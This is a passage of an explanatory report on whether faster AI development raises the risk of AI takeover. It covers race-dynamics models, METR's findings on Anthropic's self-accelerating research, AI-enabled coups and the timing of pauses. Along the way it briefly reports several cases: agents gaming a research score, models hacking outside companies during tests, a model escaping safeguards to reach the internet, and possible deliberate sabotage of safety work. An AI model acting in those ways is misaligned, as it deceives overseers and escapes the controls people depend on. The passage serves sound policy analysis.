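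Amodei says that some rival chief executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him. All these companies have a commercial reason to publicly reject handing power to AI, since critics say the idea is extremely unpopular with voters. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a handover became profitable.

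Williams does not believe Amodei's denial. He thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But Amodei has directly stated the opposite view, and his colleagues' opinions don't prove what he believes.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would start by asking people whether to build such powerful AI at all. This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude to follow, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has suggested that elected governments could eventually oversee the technology together. That would give people more power than a consultation, but only after companies had decided to build it.

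### Whether there is a stable alternative

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a good alternative to handing power to AI. Every alternative he knows of for a world with superintelligence is either worse than handover or so unstable that it would collapse. He thinks most AI leaders know that people do not want a handover, have no better plan, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will find one. The only alternative he considers at least as good as handover is not building superintelligence.

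One possible alternative is to limit AI's power. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be stable only if every developer able to exceed it complied, and a developer that secretly broke it could gain a large advantage.

Mowshowitz has found no stable alternative, but he has not shown that one is impossible. He and Sparrow favour the same remedy for different reasons. Sparrow would object even to a superintelligence that ruled well for ever, whereas Mowshowitz doubts that people could keep control if they built one. Both arguments would be much weaker if people had a reliable way to overrule a system far more intelligent than they are.

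## How faster development could raise the risk

By November 2026 nobody had found a reliable way to overrule a superintelligence or make one share people's goals. The sooner developers build one, the less time researchers have to find a way. This is the simplest reason to think faster development makes a takeover more likely as well as earlier. Developers who move faster might also cut corners, AI research might advance faster than people can check it, or legislators might fall too far behind to respond.

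### Less time for alignment research

Invented numbers can show what has to be true for lost time to matter. Suppose that researchers have two years between the first AI systems worth studying and the first that could take control, and that two years of preparation leave a 50% chance of takeover. Suppose also that each further year cuts the chance by a fifth. Three years then leave 40%, and four leave 32%:

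50% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%

If development went twice as fast, the four years would become two and the chance would go back up to 50%. The size of the increase depends on how much each year helps:

| Years of preparation | Each extra year cuts the chance by a fifth | Each extra year cuts it by a fiftieth | Extra years do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| 4 | 32% | 48% | 50% |
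| 5 | 26% | 47% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, the speed of development affects only when the takeover happens. Nobody can tell from observation which column is closest to the truth, because no takeover has happened and nobody can rerun history with slower development.

How much an extra year of alignment research helps probably depends on the models available to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. He believes developers could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if they spent an extra year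 or two on alignment before models became critically capable.

On this view, the most useful time comes late, when models are advanced enough to show the relevant faults but too weak to do lasting damage. Faster progress shortens that period in particular.

Companies could make up for some of the lost time by hiring more researchers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what Amodei wants them to do with the time, including studying what happens inside models and testing them for longer. More researchers could share the work of studying models, but they couldn't shorten a test of whether a correction still works after six months of heavy use.

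Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, he writes, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This would be subordination only if people could never get the computers back. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He calls this "pacing" and does not want development to stop.

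Christiano also favours slowing down, but his lectures give a reason to doubt that each year of delay would help as much as Amodei hopes. He thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the available fixes, including penalties for cheating. A company could spend a year on such fixes and end up with a model that only looks safer.

Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds of a takeover applies only if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. He warns in Christiano and Wiblin that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events behind the number, so any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion", and someone else might say 10% or 90%. He hopes the real probability is much lower because he does not expect developers to take the fastest route, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even under realistic policies.

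Christiano's 50% estimate cannot show how much risk speed adds, because he gives no number for a slower path. The estimate also assumes both that development is fast and that developers choose the easiest method. Developers who always chose the easiest method might skip precautions even with plenty of time, so some of the 50% may come from that choice rather than from speed.

Amodei's "year or two" and Christiano's even odds are rough estimates based on judgement. Both men have worked on AI safety for about a decade and see evidence that outsiders do not, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously.

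### Race dynamics

Even a company with plenty of time might rush if it feared that a rival would finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

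score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Differences in skill usually decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals by skimping on safety.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity (*e* = 0) is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while one with full enmity (*e* = 1) considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

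Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, it gains and loses as follows:

gain = reduction × (1 ÷ μ) × s × e

loss = reduction × (1 ÷ n)

When a team cuts safety, its gain is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much it prefers its own victory to a rival's. Its loss is the extra chance of causing a disaster, which matters only if it wins. Each of *n* equally matched teams wins one time in *n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

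For example, if two teams with full enmity and μ = 1 both started at 90% of full safety, a team that cut one percentage point would gain 0.009 and lose 0.005, so it would cut. Its rival would do the same, and they would continue down to 50%, where the gain and loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster would then be 50%. Both teams would be better off if both had kept full safety, because each would still win half the time and its AI would always work.

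The formulas for the chance of disaster depend on what the teams know. In each case there is a cut-off for μ above which skill matters enough for at least some winners to take full precautions:

| What each team knows | Cut-off | Chance of disaster below the cut-off | Chance of disaster at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Only its own | en − e + 1 | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
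| Everyone's | e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

Putting numbers into these formulas shows how much each factor matters:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
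| Two teams, full enmity, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely. A team with only a one-in-five chance of winning will probably never face the consequences of skipping precautions, so it skips more of them. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

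Less enmity between teams makes disaster less likely, because losing to a rival is less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, which would also leave fewer teams.

They were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. A team that knows it is weak has to cut precautions to have any chance of winning. If all teams know everyone's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. Under full enmity, its level of safety equals its lead, so a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of full precautions. Teams that know nothing about their own position have neither of these reasons to cut precautions.

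The model has no variable for time. If a shortage of chips delayed every team by two years, μ, *n* and *e* would stay the same, and so would the chance of disaster. The model therefore gives more support to the claim that rivalry is dangerous than to the claim that speed is. Rivalry and speed often go together, since a company that fears losing will work faster and take fewer precautions. But slowing development would reduce this danger only if it also eased the rivalry or made skipping precautions less rewarding.

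In the model, a promise to be careful also reduces the risk more if rivals believe it. If one of the two teams at 50% safety adopted full precautions without the other knowing, the careful team would win only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster would fall only slightly, to 44%. If the other team knew, its best choice would be to raise its own safety to about 82% of the full level, and the chance of disaster would fall to 12%. Armstrong and colleagues do not give these figures, but the figures follow from the same assumptions. With five teams the improvement would be smaller, since the other four would still be racing one another.

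This is an argument for the first step Amodei proposes, which is for companies to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as some bank regulators work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and his third is for governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Evaluators who report on precautions would help rivals trust one another. But under the model, they could make the race more dangerous if they also revealed how close each company was to winning.

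In the model, all teams feel the same enmity, act at once and cannot learn from a rival's near-disaster. No regulator punishes them, and no customer refuses to buy an unreliable product. In practice, some safety work makes products more useful, so it may slow a company down less than the model assumes. These simplifications probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. But the model also assumes that any team can achieve total safety if it is willing to slow down enough. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, even a team with no rivals could cause a disaster, and the zeros in the table are too optimistic.

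The model's incentives are still easy to recognise in 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing while their companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone, so this need not be hypocrisy.

Governments are rivals too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This suspicion has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China. A country that expects a slowdown to lock in its rival's lead has little reason to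 join. The rivalry can soften, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Amodei's own strategy has a similar tension. He says Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds in attracting staff and customers, so rivals copy its precautions to compete. He says this works best when the careful company is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore pushes others to race towards superintelligence while encouraging them to be careful, and that its own precautions are far from adequate. Whether Anthropic has made the race safer depends on which effect is larger. As an example of the good effect, Amodei says rivals became more interested in a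 practice after job candidates told them they had chosen Anthropic because of it. This is evidence that companies copy one another, but it doesn't show that they copied enough to make up for the faster pace.

### AI research that outruns the people checking it

Recursive self-improvement could shorten the gap between models until people have no time to test one before its successor is ready. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, and each model doubles the speed of research on the next. The second model takes six months, the third three months, and the fourth six weeks. If testers need three months for each model, they finish testing the first well before the second is ready. But by the time they finish testing the third, the company has built the fourth and fifth.

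The company could wait for the testers to finish, but then development could move only as fast as testing. A company in a race has a reason to use a barely tested model to build the next one instead. An unnoticed fault in that model might then affect its successors, because the faulty model would be writing their code and perhaps grading their work.

The doublings in this example might not continue. Researchers also need chips, electricity and time for experiments to run, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find. If each model sped up research by less than the one before, the gaps between models would shrink more slowly, and testers would have longer to adapt.

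Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller amount, because programming is only part of the work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how much more each researcher achieves as a result. He stresses that the answer depends on his assumptions and that some of his colleagues disagree. If programming takes up half of a 16-hour job and becomes eight times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, the job takes nine hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the job would still take eight hours.

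Better evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to results from unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. METR estimated overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, based partly on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that improvement on that index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

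Anthropic's published estimates were lower. It put the increase at 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as thezvi notes, and later at 1.7 times with the release of Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's 1.7 is well within METR's interval, so the two estimates disagree less than they seem to. On these figures, the pace has clearly increased but may not have doubled.

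METR is confident that the increase did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the increase. If the pace of progress doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times its earlier level.

Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

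The overall estimate could also be too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report a warning from METR, similar to Naam's, that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. However, METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

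The loop still includes people. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as finding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". Full recursive self-improvement, which would need no human researchers, had therefore not begun at Anthropic by October 2026.

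METR's figures show how fast capabilities are growing, but not how fast testing, monitoring and security are improving, so they cover only one side of the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

Some signs suggest that checks on Anthropic have not kept up. In February 2026 the company argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought it did not adequately support this conclusion, though METR did not show that the conclusion was wrong. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government that relied on the August report would have thought it had more time than it did.

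Anthropic also removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. McCandlish defended the cuts partly on commercial grounds and partly on the grounds that publishing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Both reasons come from competition. The second may well be right, but the cuts leave outsiders less able to check the process that worries them.

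Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands. Amodei wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", so he does not expect company policies to be enough.

### Laws and institutions that adapt too slowly

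Any such legislation would have to pass while the models it covered were changing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

Even official descriptions of AI go out of date quickly. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, appeared in January 2025. Later that year, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced an extra update. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%, and models that reason through a problem before answering had gone from a novelty to everyday use. If the pace of progress doubles, a report will fall as far behind in one year as it used to in two.

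Suppose legislators need three years to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and start enforcing it. If AI progress continues at its old pace, the first models they regulate will be three years more advanced than the ones they had in mind. If the pace doubles, the gap will equal six years of progress at the old pace.

Laws can also rely on the wrong measure. California's SB 53 regulates the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The latest models will probably still exceed that threshold. But if METR is right that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, a regulator who watched only computing power would have missed that acceleration.

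Laws have lagged behind new technology before. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the US Congress did not require federal safety standards for cars until 1966. Many people died in the meantime, but Congress could still make later cars safer. If AI permanently subordinated humanity, people would have no similar chance to fix the problem with a later law.

Faster development could also raise the risk of gradual disempowerment by giving people less time to win protections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens can demand protection while the economy and the army still need them. If AI took over half of all paid work in 20 years, a country that votes every four years would hold about five elections while workers still had some of their old bargaining power. If it took five years, there might be only one. Workers could use the extra elections to win a share in the profits or limits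 on what governments may automate. These protections might prevent disempowerment, or at least keep people fed and free if it happened. But workers could also waste the extra time, as many industrial towns did despite decades of warning that their factories would close.

A slower pace would also give companies and governments more time to work out agreements. Amodei accepts that passing laws takes time and wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime. But he warns that some kinds of coordination would face legal obstacles and need government support. Competition law, for example, generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so even some voluntary agreements may have to wait for governments to act.

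Governments do sometimes act quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid-19. But the danger was visible to everyone, and Congress mostly had to spend money through existing institutions. Inspecting AI companies requires people who understand the systems and have access to them. If Christiano is right that AI systems could confuse the public about who caused a crisis, the danger might also be much harder to see than a pandemic.

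Christiano therefore wants to act before there is a crisis. In Wiblin's summary of Christiano's third lecture, the measures range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management to "hit the brakes later when it counts". On this argument, slowing early could help even if alignment research made little progress, because it would make a later halt possible. It would help much less if companies and governments spent the time building more capable models and put off these preparations.

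## Arguments that speed does not raise the risk, or lowers it

Slowing AI development has risks too, some of which could make subordination more likely. A careful company might lose its lead to a careless one, and a government powerful enough to hold back every developer might abuse that power. Some critics think a delay would only postpone the dangers, or that nobody can slow AI down.

### A careless rival

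In the example of lost preparation time, a year of extra work cut the chance of an AI takeover from 40% to 32%. That example had only one developer. Suppose that a rival is close behind, takes fewer precautions, and would create a 60% chance of takeover if it built the system first. If the leader goes ahead now, it certainly arrives first and the risk is 40%. If it waits a year, the rival overtakes it with probability *q*:

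risk after waiting = (1 − q) × 32% + q × 60%

If the rival has a 10% chance of overtaking, the risk after waiting is about 35%, so the delay is worthwhile. If it has a 50% chance, the risk is 46%, and the leader should not have waited. The two choices are equally risky when:

q = (40% − 32%) ÷ (60% − 32%) ≈ 29%

This break-even point depends heavily on how careless the rival is and how much a year of preparation helps:

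| Risk if the rival builds it first | Break-even *q* if a year cuts the leader's risk to 32% | Break-even *q* if a year cuts it only to 39.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62% | 14% |
| 60% | 29% | 4% |
| 80% | 17% | 2% |

The case against waiting is therefore strongest for people who doubt that extra alignment research achieves much. It fails if the rival is as careful as the leader, because the risk is then 40% at worst. The figures also depend on the leader being certain to win without the delay. If the rival already had a 10% chance of arriving first, the delay could raise that chance by another 26 percentage points before it stopped reducing the risk.

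The argument against slowing down depends heavily on who the rival is. Amodei thinks a complete halt is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a US company that waited a year alone would almost certainly lose its lead, but probably to another US company, whose precautions might be no worse. If all the US companies waited together, their only rivals would be Chinese developers. thezvi believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that if China were the only objection to a pause, there would be ways to manage it.

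The formula also leaves out ways a fast leader helps its rivals. They can copy its methods or steal its models, and a more capable model is more worth stealing. When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, it used some of the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters that protect its models from theft, as Gangwar reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). Such a delay could slow rivals as well as the leader.

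### People who use AI to rule other people

The argument about rivals is most persuasive when the rival is a dictatorship, which could use advanced AI to control its citizens and threaten its neighbours. People controlled by a government in this way would be no freer than people controlled by AI itself.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could seize power even in a democracy. One way is the coup Scott Alexander imagines, in which a president has a robot army that obeys only him. Someone at an AI company could also train models with a secret loyalty to himself, which they might keep after the army bought them. Or a few people could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves, so that nobody else could match them.

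This danger is a reason to hurry only if the fastest developer is unlikely to abuse its power. Davidson and colleagues worry about people already in the lead, including the heads of AI companies and of democratic governments. Faster progress could also make it easier for them to stage a coup. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its competitors when AI makes its research ten times faster. Six months of work is then worth five years of progress at the old pace, and nobody outside the company may have systems good enough to detect a plot. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to check models for hidden loyalties and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems, but both measures would take time to arrange.

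Enforcing a slowdown could also concentrate power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Le Pogam also expects rules for the most advanced developers to favour established companies, which can afford enough lawyers to help write those rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the companies instead. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed the slowdown.

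How much power enforcement would concentrate depends on its form. A medicines agency can keep a drug off the market for years, but it doesn't manufacture drugs, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. An AI agency that could only delay a model would have similarly limited power, and a fixed waiting period would leave its officials even less discretion. Slowing AI down by merging the leading companies into a single government project would be much more dangerous, because it would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

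### Overhang

A pause in training new models would not stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. The computing power and know-how that build up unused during a pause are called an overhang, and they could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year. Developers who train a new model each year would use four times as much computing power each time. After a two-year pause, their next model could use 16 times as much as their last, and people would have no experience with the model that would have come in between.

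Altman made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He favoured starting early and progressing gradually, partly to avoid a build-up of unused computing power. As Business Standard notes, he wanted gradual deployment so that society could adapt and policymakers could respond.

Overhang makes progress more abrupt, but it does not take developers further than they would have got without the pause. In the example, they would have reached 16 times the computing power by the same date. The pause gives everyone two years before a more capable model exists, but it also removes the chance to learn from the intermediate model. It raises the risk only if learning from that model would have reduced it more than the extra two years do.

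The jump could also be smaller than 16-fold. AI companies buy most of the advanced chips, so manufacturers would probably build fewer if investors expected a long pause. Regulators could end a pause in stages, for example by letting each new training run use no more than twice the computing power of the last. But a limit on computing power would not prevent a jump caused by know-how built up during the pause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee's personal view that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap would therefore have to tighten as methods improved.

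The size of an overhang depends on the length of the delay. At the same growth rate, a six-week delay would increase available computing power by about 17%, so this objection applies much more to a long halt than to pacing.

### Learning from systems in use

Engineers often find out what is wrong with a machine by using it, and AI developers may too. On this argument, building capable models sooner lets everyone learn sooner how they fail. The events of 2026 support this, because few people outside the field took seriously the idea of AI agents breaking into other companies until agents did so, and several developers became more cautious afterwards.

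But those events also show how long learning can take. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google hacked outside organisations during tests. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

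Learning from experience requires a capable model and enough time to study it. Faster development provides capable models sooner but leaves less time to study each one. If a new model arrives every three months, a lesson that takes four months to learn comes too late for the next one. This kind of learning also works only for failures that people survive and can reverse.

### AI that works on safety

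Faster AI development might also speed up safety research. If it sped up work on controlling AI as much as work on AI itself, the gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe would not widen.

Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back, a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 50%. Two human researchers reached 23% in a week, and the agents reached 97% after five more days.

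The result is less impressive than it looks. The agents' best method made no clear difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, such as ignoring the weak model's answers, and people had to catch them. The experiment also suited AI because a program could score each attempt, whereas nobody has such a score for whether a superintelligence would respect people's wishes.

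Research that makes AI more capable has a clear score more often than safety research does. Business Standard describes how Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits. An automatic evaluator graded each design, and the model improved it with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times as efficient as published ones. If AI is most useful where a program can check the answer, it may speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

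Developers can counteract this by giving AI to safety researchers first. Anthropic does so on a small scale. According to Freedom Bunker, the company now waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, but lets it work on safety immediately. If the delay were much longer, safety research could keep most of the benefit of more capable AI while capabilities advanced more slowly. A misaligned model might still do the safety work badly on purpose.

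Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly wants developers to choose between technologies. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he argues for accelerating those that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, air filters and rapid vaccine production. Strong defences would make it harder for a rogue AI system or an aspiring dictator to gain control. Amodei, too, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly.

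A discovery that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 illustrates how hard it is to speed up only defence. Unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm that weakened the company's long-term confidence in two encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and independent cryptographers said the method was no practical threat. If it had been, the same knowledge would have helped both attackers and defenders, but attackers could have used it at once, while defenders would have needed years to replace encryption across the world. Defenders benefit from powerful AI mainly if they get it early and have time to act on what it finds.

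Buterin doesn't oppose slowing down either. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI would also delay whatever good it could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. He deliberately considers only people who are alive today, and in his simplest example he counts how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, if all goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live for about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases their life expectancy when:

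(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%

This is an argument for building superintelligence at some point, but not necessarily for building it quickly. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the chance of disaster is 40% now and would be 32% after a year's work, then on a rough version of Bostrom's count:

build now: 60% of people benefit

build in a year: 99.25% × 68% ≈ 67.5% benefit

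In Bostrom's simpler model, waiting a year is better, even though 60 million people die in the meantime, as long as the delay cuts the risk by more than about half a percentage point. His more detailed models also allow for factors such as people caring less about the distant future. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to reach the required capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Bostrom warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

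The 97% figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would be worth building only if the risk were below 33%.

Counting years of life also treats some kinds of subordination as success. If an AI permanently ruled humanity but kept everyone healthy for 1,400 years, this calculation would show no loss. Sparrow would object that these people were pets. Bostrom also sets aside future generations, which leaves out the people who would be born under such a government and could never change it. He says openly that he is looking at only part of the question, so these omissions don't refute him, but they matter more for subordination than for extinction.

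### If no runaway acceleration is near

Naam's doubts about capability measurements suggest another objection. If agents can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, AI may still be far from running research by itself. People would then have time to adapt at the current pace, and a speed limit would guard against something that isn't imminent.

Such a limit need not be expensive if Naam is right. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor. He compared the rule to the control rods that stop a nuclear reaction from accelerating. Its effect depends on how fast development already is. If we assume that work on the next model stops during a two-month wait:

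| Time to develop a model without the wait | Time with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 17% |
| 6 months | 8 months | 33% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 200% |

The wait adds little while models take a year to develop, but it would triple the development time if AI had cut that to a month. In practice it would slow progress less than this, because researchers could keep working with the older model. That work could also make the rule less effective, and so could a company splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as "much more capable".

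Someone who accepts that AI is accelerating could still argue that the delays on offer are too short to matter. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. If a full year cuts the chance of takeover by a fifth, as in the earlier example, and the benefit builds up steadily, six weeks would lower it from 40% to about 39%. The delay would be worthwhile only if it raised a careless rival's chance of arriving first by less than about five percentage points. A one-point reduction would matter a great deal if the numbers were real, since it concerns everyone's future, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in every other number here.

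### Whether anyone can slow down

Some critics of pacing say it is impossible because anyone who slows down will lose to competitors who don't. An opinion piece in Savage Minds blames this on private ownership and competition, and predicts that AI companies will take only token measures. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) mentions an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to agree on than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

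The events of 2026 do not support the strongest version of this claim. In July, after news of the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,400 employees of large AI companies signed a petition to bring the pace of development under control. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got past safeguards and reached the internet without permission. It also halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work. It said no incident had prompted the decision, and that it would wait longer if not satisfied by January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

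OpenAI and Anthropic could both have lost customers by waiting. OpenAI says its pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after it listed on the stock market, when it had new shareholders to please. But its share sale had raised a record $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's claim that training would otherwise have begun in November.

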